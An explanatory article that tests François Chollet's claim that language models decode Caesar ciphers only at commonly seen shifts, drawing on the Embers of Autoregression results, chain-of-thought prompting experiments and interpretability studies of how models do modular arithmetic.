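# Chollet's Caesar-cipher argument that language models memorize rather than reason

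## What did Chollet say about Caesar ciphers, and what was it meant to show?

In June 2024 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, said that large language models (LLMs) can work a Caesar cipher, one of the simplest secret codes, only at the few settings that appear often on the internet. He took this as a sign that LLMs, which are neural networks trained to predict text, store particular cases and lack the general method. Two months later he used the example again in a conference talk, with a different number, and drew a broader conclusion.

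### The cipher

A Caesar cipher, or shift cipher, replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The number of places is the shift, n. At a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, because C moves to F, A to D and T to W. At a shift of 9 it becomes LJC, and at 13 it becomes PNG.

If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to 25 for Z, the whole cipher comes down to one addition per letter:

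coded letter = (original letter + n) mod 26

"Mod 26", short for modulo 26, means the remainder after division by 26, so letters shifted past Z wrap around to A. For example, T is 19, so a shift of 9 gives 28, which has a remainder of 2, the number for C. Decoding subtracts n instead of adding it. Only the value of n differs from one shift to the next. The cipher with a shift of 13 is called rot-13, and applying it twice restores the original text, since 13 + 13 = 26.

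### The launch of the ARC Prize

Chollet created Keras, a widely used neural-network library. On 11 June 2024, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a $1 million competition. According to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet said at the launch that current systems memorize millions of patterns and apply them to new inputs, which works well until the problem contains some novelty. The cipher came up when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both men for the launch in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024).

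ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on very basic knowledge, such as counting and symmetry. Every puzzle is new, so a solver cannot simply recall the answer. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%. The best LLM-based entry had reached about 35%, and only after training on millions of generated puzzles and then again on each test puzzle as it came up. Without that last step, he said, it scored 1 or 2%.

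### Two senses of reasoning

Patel objected that LLMs already did well on tests of reasoning such as GSM8K, a collection of school math problems on which leading models scored about 95%. Chollet called GSM8K a memorization benchmark. Patel answered that a model still has to think about the fractions in a problem and combine several calculations. Chollet said that it depends on what one means by reasoning, and gave two definitions.

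Under one definition, reasoning means recognizing the type of problem, retrieving a stored method for solving it, and running that method with the new values. Chollet called the stored method a program template, and he was content to let people call this process reasoning. Under the other definition, reasoning means program synthesis, in which a solver with no stored method for a problem builds one from smaller parts it already has. Chollet thought this was far harder and that LLMs were very poor at it.

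In a written statement reproduced in the forum post *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet uses the equation ax + b = c to illustrate the difference between retrieving a program and synthesizing one. Someone who learned the steps for finding x at school retrieves them and puts in the new numbers. Someone who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and works out how to isolate x, has synthesized a program. Chollet wrote that LLMs mostly retrieve, and do it badly, because their stored programs are smooth functions fitted to training examples rather than exact rules. One participant in the discussion there asked why the two people must be doing categorically different things, when they might just as well be a weaker and a stronger version of the same system, and Chollet's statement doesn't directly answer this.

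Chollet uses "memorization" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. Patel objected that nobody would say a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorized" algebra. Chollet replied that a person who learns to add has memorized a program and reapplies it without ever synthesizing it.

A model could handle Caesar ciphers in several ways. It might store a separate table for each shift that appears often in its training data, such as one that maps A to D, B to E and so on for a shift of 3, and another for a shift of 5. Such a model could encode a new sentence, but only at those shifts. It might instead store a single template, "move each letter n places", which would work at every shift. Chollet would still call that memorized. Or it might store no method and build one when somebody explains the task. Chollet's claim about the cipher implies that LLMs store separate tables.

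### What he said on the podcast

About 26 minutes into the interview, Patel argued that training a model on more text gives it a general ability to learn. His example was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when its prompt included the grammar book and dictionary. Chollet replied that if Patel were right, LLMs would do well on ARC, whose puzzles even children can solve. He then cited the cipher as a further sign that models reapply what they have memorized.

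Chollet said that LLMs can solve a Caesar cipher, which he called "a very complex algorithm", because it comes up often on the internet and they have memorized it. He said they can do it for a shift n of "like three or five", because online examples use those numbers so often, but fail with "an arbitrary number like nine". He concluded that the model has "memorized specific cases" and does not encode the general form of the algorithm. If it could synthesize the algorithm on the fly, he argued, "the value of n would not matter at all", since a different n does not make the problem any more complex.

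Chollet gave this example in conversation, and he named no model, gave no success rates and described no test. He called the shift the "transposition length", which is confusing because cryptographers use "transposition" for codes that rearrange letters instead of replacing them. It is also unclear what "solve" covers. It could mean encoding a message at a stated shift, decoding one at a stated shift, or decoding one without being told the shift, which is the hardest of the three because the solver must first find the shift. Anyone who wants to check the claim has to decide which of these to test.

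Chollet's reasoning also has a gap. He inferred from failure at a shift of nine that LLMs don't synthesize programs, but a model with the fill-in-the-blank template would succeed at that shift without synthesizing anything. So if LLMs do fail there for the reason he gave, they lack even the template, which is a more damaging finding than the one he drew. Success at a shift of nine would not show synthesis either, by his own definitions.

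Patel replied, "I think this is true of humans as well." Chollet agreed that people rely on memorized patterns all the time, but said they can also adapt to situations they have never met. When Patel brought up chess grandmasters, whose skill depends on familiar positions, Chollet called it an excellent example, because chess at the highest level is all about memorization. Neither man applied the comparison between people and models to the cipher. It seems to favour Chollet there, at least for encoding, because a person who understands the rule can count nine places as reliably as three, if a little more slowly.

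Patel made a stronger objection when he went back to Gemini and the rare language. Chollet said he would assume that the model had found the template it needed somewhere in its training data. Later in the interview, Patel complained that whenever models cope with something new, Chollet calls it interpolation, meaning a blend of things already seen. The complaint has some force, because Chollet could explain away almost any success by appealing to an unidentified template. It applies less to the cipher example, which includes a definite prediction about which numbers work and which do not that anyone with access to a model could test.

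In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024), the forum writer JWS treated the cipher and ARC as the empirical basis for Chollet's position. JWS, who shares Chollet's scepticism about LLMs, added in a footnote that the cipher claim had seemed doubtful at first but was "actually true".

### The keynote version

In August 2024 Chollet gave the keynote at AGI-24, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Seattle. The recording came out that October as Chollet (2024), *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction*. He included the cipher in a list of weaknesses that, in his view, LLMs had shown from the beginning. He again said that the models succeed with shifts of three and five, and attributed this to how common those shifts are in online examples, but this time the shift that fails is 13. He concluded that the models don't really understand the algorithm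 and have memorized it only for particular values.

Thirteen was a strange choice, because rot-13 is the only shift with a name and a long history of use online, and researchers had already found that GPT-4 did well at it. Chollet did not say in either talk that models could handle a shift of 13, so a retelling in which he says they can handle rot-13 and little else misreports him, though it may describe the models more accurately.

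He also used the cipher to support a wider claim. He told the audience his hypothesis was that an LLM's performance depends purely on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is. A model can do a very complex task if it has had the chance to memorize the solution, but it can't do a very simple one that is unfamiliar. The cipher at a shift of 3 is his example of a supposedly complex but familiar task, and the ARC puzzles are his example of easy but new ones. This pairing depends on calling the cipher complex, but its algorithm is simple, with just one small addition per letter.

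"Not at all" is a strong phrase, and other remarks in the same talk are hard to reconcile with it. Chollet went on to say that LLMs have trouble multiplying numbers and sorting lists even though they have seen millions of examples, so the models do badly even on familiar tasks. He could answer that the particular numbers are unfamiliar even when the type of task is not. Familiarity would then mean closeness to individual examples, which is much harder to measure than how often a given shift appears on the web.

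Chollet conceded that particular failures tend to disappear fairly quickly, which affects how anyone can test his argument. Companies collect the questions that models get wrong and pay people to write correct answers for further training. He estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people do this work full-time, and said that many of the examples on his slides probably already worked on some of the latest models. He denied that this amounts to progress in understanding, since each repair deals with one question at a time and a change of wording or variable names can bring the failure back.

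He had said much the same that June on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, *Mindscape*, using an old trick question as his example. Early versions of ChatGPT, when asked whether a kilogram of steel weighs more than two kilograms of feathers, replied that the two weigh the same, because the usual version of the puzzle has equal weights. Training then taught the models to use the numbers in that puzzle, but Chollet maintained that small variations on other well-known puzzles still made them fail. On this view, a later model that succeeds at a shift of nine does not by itself refute him, because somebody may have patched that case. A patched model should still fail on shifts or wordings that the patch did not cover.

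### The argument in four premises

Neither talk sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. LLMs succeed at the shifts that are common online and fail at the rare ones.
2. Every shift is equally hard, so a system that held the general method would do equally well at all of them.
3. Therefore an LLM that shows this pattern has stored specific cases of the cipher and not the general method.
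4. LLMs work this way in general: they retrieve what they have stored and do not build new methods.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, but Chollet gave no measurements to support it. Premise 2 relies on the arithmetic fact that adding 9 modulo 26 uses the same operation as adding 3. It also assumes that a system with the method will apply it equally well for any n, and Chollet gave no separate argument for that. He inferred premise 3 from the first two.

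Chollet used the example to support premise 4, though a single cipher could never establish it alone. His other support was chiefly the low scores of LLMs on ARC and his account of them as curves fitted to data. He told Carroll that an LLM is a "program database" and that intelligence is the programmer, who knows far less than the database contains but can write something new. He used the cipher to show an LLM relying on its stored programs in a task so simple that anyone can see what the missing program would be.

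## Did the models of the time decode only the common shifts?

Chollet's first premise is that LLMs succeed at the common shifts and fail at the rare ones. In September 2023, nine months before the podcast, a group at Princeton University published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on all 25 shifts. The results support the premise for GPT-4, the stronger of the two, although Chollet got two of his four numbers wrong.

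### The test

LLMs spend most of their training on autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it, using internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this training to affect LLMs even on tasks that seem unrelated to it. In particular, they predicted that a model would do better at a task that appears often in web text than at a rarer task of equal difficulty. The Caesar cipher suited this test because every shift uses the same operation, but some shifts are far more popular than others.

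They took 100 ordinary sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, and asked both models to decode them at each shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt named the shift, so the models did not have to work it out, and gave one example of an English sentence with its coded form. They used basic prompting, which asks for the answer directly, without written intermediate steps. They counted an answer as wrong if it had even one wrong word.

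LLMs read text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words, so the group tested whether the models could still identify individual letters. When asked to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%.

To estimate how common each shift is, the group searched C4, a large collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13". They read the matches, discarded false ones such as references to a gene called ROT2, and counted the documents that discussed each shift. The three most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. Thirteen was by far the most common, appearing about 60 times as often as 2 and over 100 times as often as 12. People use 1 because it is the simplest illustration, 3 because Julius Caesar used it, and 13 because online forums have long used it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

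These counts are rough. They include documents that mention a shift without showing any coded text, and they represent the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if that data resembles C4. The group also searched for coded words directly, but too many of them had other meanings. For example, "stop" at a shift of 25 is "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. Still, such errors would have to be very large to erase a sixtyfold difference.

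### What GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could decode

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and at least 50% at a shift of 13. At each of the other 22 shifts it decoded less than 3%. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

The size of the shift can't explain this. GPT-4 scored 2% at a shift of 2, which lies between its two best shifts. If it were counting through the alphabet, it should have done better at a shift of 2 than at 3.

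Thirteen is the most useful shift for telling the explanations apart. Success at 1 and 3 alone would be ambiguous, because those shifts are easy as well as common. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, point out that a decoder can count in either direction, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. The number of steps needed for each letter is then the smaller of n and 26 − n:

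steps = min(n, 26 − n)

A shift of 13 was one of the three that GPT-4 could handle, even though it requires the most steps. If accuracy depended on the number of steps, 13 would have been the worst shift. Prabhakar and colleagues also gave the same version of GPT-4 single seven-letter words instead of sentences. With basic prompting it scored zero at most shifts, so the length of the original sentences was not the main problem.

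Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues say the reason is unclear, and suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, while 13 appears mostly on forums. Tutorials could also give a model much more to learn from, because they usually print a message next to its coded form, whereas someone hiding a spoiler posts only the code.

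### Chollet's four numbers

Across his two talks Chollet named four shifts.

| Shift | Chollet's claim | Among the three most common in C4? | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | works | yes | 76% | 0% |
| 5 | works | no | under 3% | 0% |
| 9 | fails | no | under 3% | 0% |
| 13 | fails | yes, the most common | at least 50% | 21% |

Chollet was right about GPT-4 for shifts of 3 and 9 but wrong for 5 and 13. He had told Patel that 5 was a very common number in online examples, but the C4 counts don't support that. The name "rot-5" does appear online, but it also refers to a scheme for encoding numbers, which McCoy's group left out of their count.

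The mistake about 13 is odd, because Chollet knew of *Embers of Autoregression*. According to Metacast's transcript of the keynote, he recommended the paper to his audience as a study of how changing names or numbers can break an LLM's performance, and shortly afterwards said that models fail at 13. In the example near the start of the paper, GPT-4 decodes a sentence correctly at a shift of 13 and fails on the same sentence at 12. Perhaps he mixed up the two shifts.

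Neither mistake hurts Chollet's premise that models decode common shifts and fail at rare ones, because it doesn't depend on his having identified those shifts correctly. GPT-4 fails at a shift of 5, which is rare, and succeeds at 13, which is common, so the corrected examples fit his pattern better than the originals did. If he had been right that models fail at 13, the most common shift, the premise would have been seriously weakened.

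### Other models available in 2024

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the paper, came out in October 2024, after both talks. It added three models from other companies: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The results were less uniform than Chollet's use of the general term "LLMs" implies.

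Llama 3 and Gemini scored near zero on shift ciphers generally, although Llama 3 had a small peak at 13. They don't fit the premise that models decoded only the common shifts, because they could hardly decode even those. Claude 3 doesn't fit it either. It had a peak at 13, but it also did well at some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues took as a sign of a decoding strategy that generalizes better. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all significantly better at 13 than at 12.

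When Chollet spoke, how common a shift was did affect accuracy in several leading models, but only GPT-4 showed a sharp divide between three shifts that worked and 22 that failed. At least one model available then could decode some of the shifts it should have failed on if Chollet's account were right.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

The group found a second effect that Chollet did not mention. Accuracy depended on the message as well as the shift.

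They kept the shift at 13 and varied how probable the correct answer was as English text, which they call output probability. The likely sentences were the 100 from Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, they used another language model to swap in grammatical but improbable words, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of the second, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones, although both required shifting each letter by 13.

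McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability. Applied to decoding, it says that

P(sentence given code) is proportional to P(code given sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the code, and the second how likely that sentence is in general. For a system that has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A system that has only partly mastered it will give some weight to several sentences that nearly fit, and will tend to choose the most natural-sounding one. The group use the rule to predict what sort of errors to expect, without claiming that an LLM literally calculates these two quantities.

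They then tested for those errors directly by changing one word in each likely sentence to a similar word that made less sense. One altered sentence ended "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13 "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so the encoded text clearly distinguishes the two, but GPT-4 answered "own". Across the set, both GPT models gave the natural but wrong sentence more often than the correct one. "Owl" is a common word, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain the errors.

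At rare shifts, GPT-4's answers could be unrelated to the encoded text. McCoy and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn its answers into the correct ones. The average was 3.4 at a shift of 13 and 68.4 at a shift of 10, where GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Some failures were only partial. Given "Well, if they don't come, so be it" encoded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". This counts as wrong, but about half the words are right. A model that had tables only for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 could have got those words right only by guessing from the word lengths, the punctuation and the sample sentence in the prompt. GPT-4 may have done that, but its score of 2% at this shift still understates how much of the text it got right.

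These results complicate the idea that GPT-4 had stored specific cases of the algorithm. A stored table for a shift of 13 would always turn B into O and J into W, so it would decode nonsense as reliably as meaningful text. GPT-4 did not do this even at the most common shift. It seems to have learned an approximate link between coded and plain text, which it combined with a strong bias toward likely English. Chollet's written statement, in which he describes stored programs as fitted curves and not exact rules, matches this better than his podcast remark. His keynote hypothesis, that performance depends purely on how familiar the task is, fits these results only if the wording of the answer is part of the task.

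The same effect may explain why encoding was harder than decoding. GPT-4 correctly encoded only 21% of the likely sentences at a shift of 13. The correct output in encoding always looks like gibberish, so a bias towards natural English can't help. On the podcast, Chollet described the cipher as a way "to code a message". If he also had encoding in mind in the keynote, his claim that models fail at 13 was closer to the truth.

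### Beyond the cipher

McCoy's group found similar gaps in other tasks. These gaps are relevant to Chollet's wider claim that LLMs retrieve stored methods instead of building new ones.

In one test, the model had to form a word from the first letters of seven other words. GPT-4 got 76% right. When it had to use the second letters instead, it got 3% right, although the answers were the same in both versions. All five models in the journal article did much better with first letters.

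The group also tested arithmetic. The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web text contains many examples of it, while (7/5)x + 31 has no particular use. GPT-4 got 33% right with the first formula and none with the second. The conversion might have scored higher only because its answers were more familiar numbers, so the group then chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the conversion and zero on the other formula.

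GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. The group estimated that the first task is about 150 times as common in web text. With numbers, where people ask for ascending and descending order about equally often, GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order was evidently not difficult in itself.

This is good evidence that the effect of frequency extends well beyond ciphers. It is weaker evidence that LLMs cannot build new methods, because the rare versions hardly require one. Anyone who can apply (9/5)x + 32 only needs to replace two numbers in the formula. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the effect was smaller in o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason.

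McCoy and colleagues claimed less than Chollet did. They wrote that rare tasks are harder for LLMs than common ones, and said they were not arguing that LLMs can't do the rare ones. For that reason, they were content with basic prompting, the quickest method to run. Comparing two shifts is fair as long as both get the same kind of prompt, but a claim that a model cannot decode a shift of 9 would have to hold under every kind of prompt. The group already knew that GPT-4 did substantially better on ciphers when they had it write out intermediate steps.

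## Does failing at a rare shift show that a model lacks the general method?

With basic prompting, GPT-4 could decode text at three common shifts but almost none at the other 22. Chollet's conclusion that it lacked the general method depends on premise 2 (a system with the method would do equally well at every shift) and premise 3 (a model with GPT-4's pattern of results must have stored specific cases instead). In July 2024, between Chollet's two talks, Prabhakar and colleagues published experiments relevant to both premises. They found signs that GPT-4 had memorized one very common shift and that it could also apply a general procedure, though with frequent errors.

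### Four ways of asking

The group tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on single words. Each word had seven letters and two tokens, so that differences in how the models split up text would not distort the comparison. The group used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to estimate how probable each word was, and sorted the words into five bins, from ordinary words such as "mariner" at the top to nonsense such as "xcbrouw" at the bottom. GPT-4 had to decode 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts.

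They used four kinds of prompt:

- The basic prompt named the shift, gave one solved example and asked for the answer.
- The letter-by-letter prompt also showed the steps of the example, such as "f -> s", and asked the model to work in the same way.
- The arithmetic prompt listed a number for every letter and gave the decoding formula. The model had to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift modulo 26, and turn the result back into a letter.
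- The number prompt gave the same formula but removed the letters. The model received a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 and had to return another sequence. At a shift of 13 the answer is 18, 19, 0, 24, which is the same problem as decoding "fgnl" to "stay".

GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts with the basic prompt and averaged 32% with the letter-by-letter prompt. The arithmetic prompt raised its scores further. With the number prompt it was nearly perfect across the shifts, and most of its few errors were answers cut off by the length limit. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends, so the researchers did their detailed analysis on GPT-4 alone.

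GPT-4's 32% average is too high for a model that had memorized only the common shifts. If it had decoded every word at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and none at the others, it would have averaged 12%.

The number result is a bigger problem for Chollet's claim that models have no real understanding of the algorithm. Apart from its use of letters, the cipher consists only of subtracting n modulo 26, and GPT-4 could do that for any n. However, the prompt supplied the formula. GPT-4 therefore showed that it could fill in a general template, which is reasoning in the weaker of Chollet's two senses, but not that it could have recalled or devised the template unaided.

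The arithmetic prompt also supplied the formula and the number for each letter, yet accuracy still varied with the shift and peaked at 13. Not knowing the rule can't explain those failures. Unlike the number version, the letter version requires extra conversions, each of which can go wrong, and its answers are words, so the model's bias toward likely text can interfere. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

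Two further tests help show where the procedure came from. In one, the group spoiled the solved example by putting random letters in its steps, or by describing a shift of 13 but demonstrating a shift of 14. GPT-4 did about as well as before, which suggests it had learned to shift letters in training and used the example mainly as a guide to layout. However, the spoiled prompts printed in the paper all use a shift of 13, where memory could have made up for a bad example.

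In the other test, GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter and give only the final word. Its accuracy fell to about the level of the basic prompt. So GPT-4 could carry out the procedure in writing, but not without writing down the letters. Whether it had the general method depends on whether written work counts. For people it usually does, and we would say that someone who can do long division only on paper knows how to do it.

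### Why the size of the shift can matter

Premise 2 is true of a computer program that adds numbers exactly, but not of a system that counts through the alphabet and sometimes miscounts. Such a system has three times as many chances to miscount with a shift of 9 as with a shift of 3.

Prabhakar and colleagues call this noisy reasoning, meaning that the system follows the right procedure but each operation has some chance of failing. For a shift of n, they count min(n, 26 − n) operations per letter, which is the shorter way round the alphabet. These operations are hidden within each written step, because the model writes only "f -> s" and not how it got from one letter to the other.

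A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each operation succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is then

accuracy = 0.99^(7 × min(n, 26 − n))

| Shift | Operations per letter | Operations per word | Chance of a correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 81% |
| 9 | 9 | 63 | 53% |
| 12 | 12 | 84 | 43% |
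| 13 | 13 | 91 | 40% |
| 25 | 1 | 7 | 93% |

This imaginary system uses the same method at every shift and has memorized none of them, but its accuracy ranges from 93% to 40%. The relative gap is larger for longer messages. One of the sentences that McCoy's group used, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", has 35 letters. The system would decode it correctly 35% of the time at a shift of 3 and only 4% at a shift of 9. Anyone who saw those two scores might well conclude that the system had learned one shift and not the other.

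Language models do accumulate errors in this way, even on an easy shift. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which two later Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, moved every letter in a string forward by one place. The rule never changed, but accuracy depended on the length of the string, and a formula for accumulating errors fitted the results.

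People working in their heads also take longer and make more mistakes finding the letter five places after B than the letter one place after it, even though they know the rule. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people who practise such sums stop counting and start recalling the answers. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times* argues against the switch to recall because, with the largest number excluded, people still take longer as the number added increases, so they may just be counting faster. Even with human subjects, it is hard to tell from performance alone whether an answer comes from a procedure or from memory.

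GPT-4's results with the letter-by-letter prompt looked partly like those of the imaginary system. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, and was high again near 25, where counting forward is quick. Its mistakes also fit a counting procedure. At shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved a letter the right distance in the wrong direction. For example, a shift of 20 turns C into W. Moving W back 20 places or forward 6 recovers C, but moving it back 6 gives Q. A model with stored tables could make the same mistake by reading one in the wrong direction, but it would need tables for several rare shifts.

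Premise 2 is therefore false as Chollet stated it. A larger shift can hurt a system that applies one general procedure imperfectly. But random errors can't explain why GPT-4, with basic prompting, did so much better at a shift of 3 than at 2, or its result at 13.

### The spike at 13

The imaginary system does worst at a shift of 13, but GPT-4's accuracy spiked there with both the letter-by-letter and the arithmetic prompts. As with basic prompting, this is strong evidence of memorization, because a shift of 13 is common but not easy.

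Prabhakar and colleagues checked these influences with a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. Four factors had a statistically significant effect: the probability of the correct word, the frequency of the shift in web text, the shift itself, and the smaller of n and 26 − n. Each had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, where the p-value is the chance of seeing so strong a pattern if the factor had no effect. But with 12,500 coded words, even a modest effect can produce a tiny p-value. The frequency estimate also depends heavily on 13, by far the most common shift, so the regression adds less to the evidence from the spike than the p-value suggests.

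A comparison of GPT-4's written steps with its final answers is more revealing. The two often disagreed. GPT-4 might work out the letters S, T, A, Z and then give the answer as "stay". The group counted such cases at shifts of 4 and 13, with 100 words in each row:

| Words | Shift | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 34 | 7 | 53 |
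| Likely | 13 | 55 | 1 | 70 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 19 | 9 | 26 |

With likely words, GPT-4 could recover from a faulty step by guessing the nearest English word. It couldn't do this with nonsense words, and it recovered only once at a shift of 4, but 19 times at a shift of 13. The group suggests that at 13, GPT-4 could work out the answer through its written steps and also decode the word directly from memory, so memory could correct a faulty step. At 4, it may have had only the written steps.

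The same counts show that GPT-4's steps were entirely right for 26 of the likely words at a shift of 4 but for only 16 at a shift of 13. By this measure the procedure was worse at 13, as the noise account predicts, and memory more than made up the difference. However, two shifts are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the counts don't fit easily with the paper's text, which reports that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps. For likely words in this table, the final answers were much more accurate.

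These results suggest that Chollet's argument would be better if it compared shifts of 12 and 13 rather than 3 and 9. A system with the general method should do about as well at 12 as at 13, or slightly better at 12 if it makes counting errors. GPT-4 did much better at 13, so memory must have helped it there. But Premise 3 also requires that GPT-4 had no general method for the other shifts, and the letter-by-letter results are evidence against that. The group concludes that the model's behaviour shows "traits of both memorization and generalization".

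### What researchers have found inside models

Accuracy is indirect evidence of how a model works, and researchers can also examine its internal calculations. On the podcast, Patel brought up grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts getting new ones right. His example was modular addition, the operation behind the Caesar cipher. Chollet answered that the network first stores each input with its output, then gradually simplifies what it has stored until it also covers new cases. He called this "memorization plus regularization" and agreed that it leads to generalization. He therefore accepts that a network can learn a general rule for modular addition by fitting examples.

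*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add numbers by adding their angles. With 26 letters, a shift of 1 would be about 14 degrees and a shift of 9 about 125 degrees, and going past Z would mean passing the starting point. A network that works this way doesn't count letter by letter, so a shift of 9 need be no harder than a shift of 3. Premise 2 could hold for such a network, so whether the premise holds depends on how a system carries out the general method as well as on whether it has one.

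Researchers trained that network only on modular addition, but LLMs contain operations that work across different kinds of sequence. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and *Successor Heads* (2023) identifies some that help models get from a number, day, month or letter to the next one. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts the result back into a month. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. These findings show that LLMs can learn an operation once and reuse it, though they don't concern ciphers.

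Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) came closer to the cipher in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They mainly studied a task in which a model sees sums whose answers are 1 too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and must continue the pattern by answering 7 for 3 + 3. In Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, they found six attention heads that supply the extra 1. When they replaced those heads' output with output from a run on ordinary sums, Gemma's accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero, and it gave the ordinary answers instead. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

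They then gave Gemma a one-letter version of the Caesar cipher. The prompt showed 16 examples, such as c -> e and x -> z for a shift of 2, and Gemma had to infer the shift and apply it to another letter. It did reasonably well only at shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. Wherever it succeeded, the heads from the addition task were involved. At a shift of 2, disabling the six heads cut its accuracy to 36%, and disabling three weaker ones as well cut it to zero. Ye and colleagues had also tried messages of several letters, but Gemma's performance on those was too poor to be worth analysing.

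The shifts that worked suggest the same mixture as in GPT-4. Shifts of 25 and 24 are rare as ciphers but need little counting, because they are the same as moving back one or two places. A shift of 13 is common, though it needs the most counting. The shared heads are evidence against a completely separate mechanism for each shift, but they don't rule out stored tables. The heads may only signal which shift the examples call for, while other parts of the model look up the letter. Ye and colleagues say that other layers may carry out the operation, and they left those layers for later work. Gemma also failed at most shifts, so whatever it shared between tasks was not a working general method for the cipher.

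### What failure and success can prove

A model that fails at a rare shift may lack a general method, make mistakes in applying one, or have one that the prompt didn't lead it to use. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by changing the prompt and examining the whole pattern of errors. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that spelled out a strategy improved models' accuracy most at the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts included instructions for letters that pass the end of the alphabet. Larger shifts affect more of these letters. Decoding moves 3 of the 26 letters back past A at a shift of 3, and 9 at a shift of 9. The gains were uneven, though. At a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved and OpenAI's GPT-4o got worse.

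Success at every shift would show that a model knows more than the common ones, but not that it has the general method. All 25 tables together contain just 650 pairs of letters, which a large model could easily store. Right answers can also come from a faulty method. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma got some sums right in base 8, a number system that uses only the digits 0 to 7, because the base-10 answer happened to be the same. It mostly failed when the two answers differed.

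By the standard Chollet applied to people who learn to add, a perfect score at all 25 shifts would show only that a model had a general stored program, not that it could do program synthesis. The cipher can therefore provide evidence that a model's stored methods are narrow, but not that the model builds new ones. To show that, a model would have to solve a problem for which it had no stored method.

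Chollet could reply that it matters how few shifts GPT-4 could decode. In his keynote he said that someone who knows how to add should be able to add any two numbers, not just familiar ones or numbers close to them. GPT-4 knew the alphabet and could subtract modulo 26, and the web is full of explanations that describe the cipher as one rule for any shift n. Yet with a basic prompt it failed to combine this knowledge at 22 of the 25 shifts. If it had a general program, it could use it only when told to write out the steps, and even then it was usually wrong. On this view, noise is a sign of the weakness, because a system that had learned the exact rule would not make more errors as n increased.

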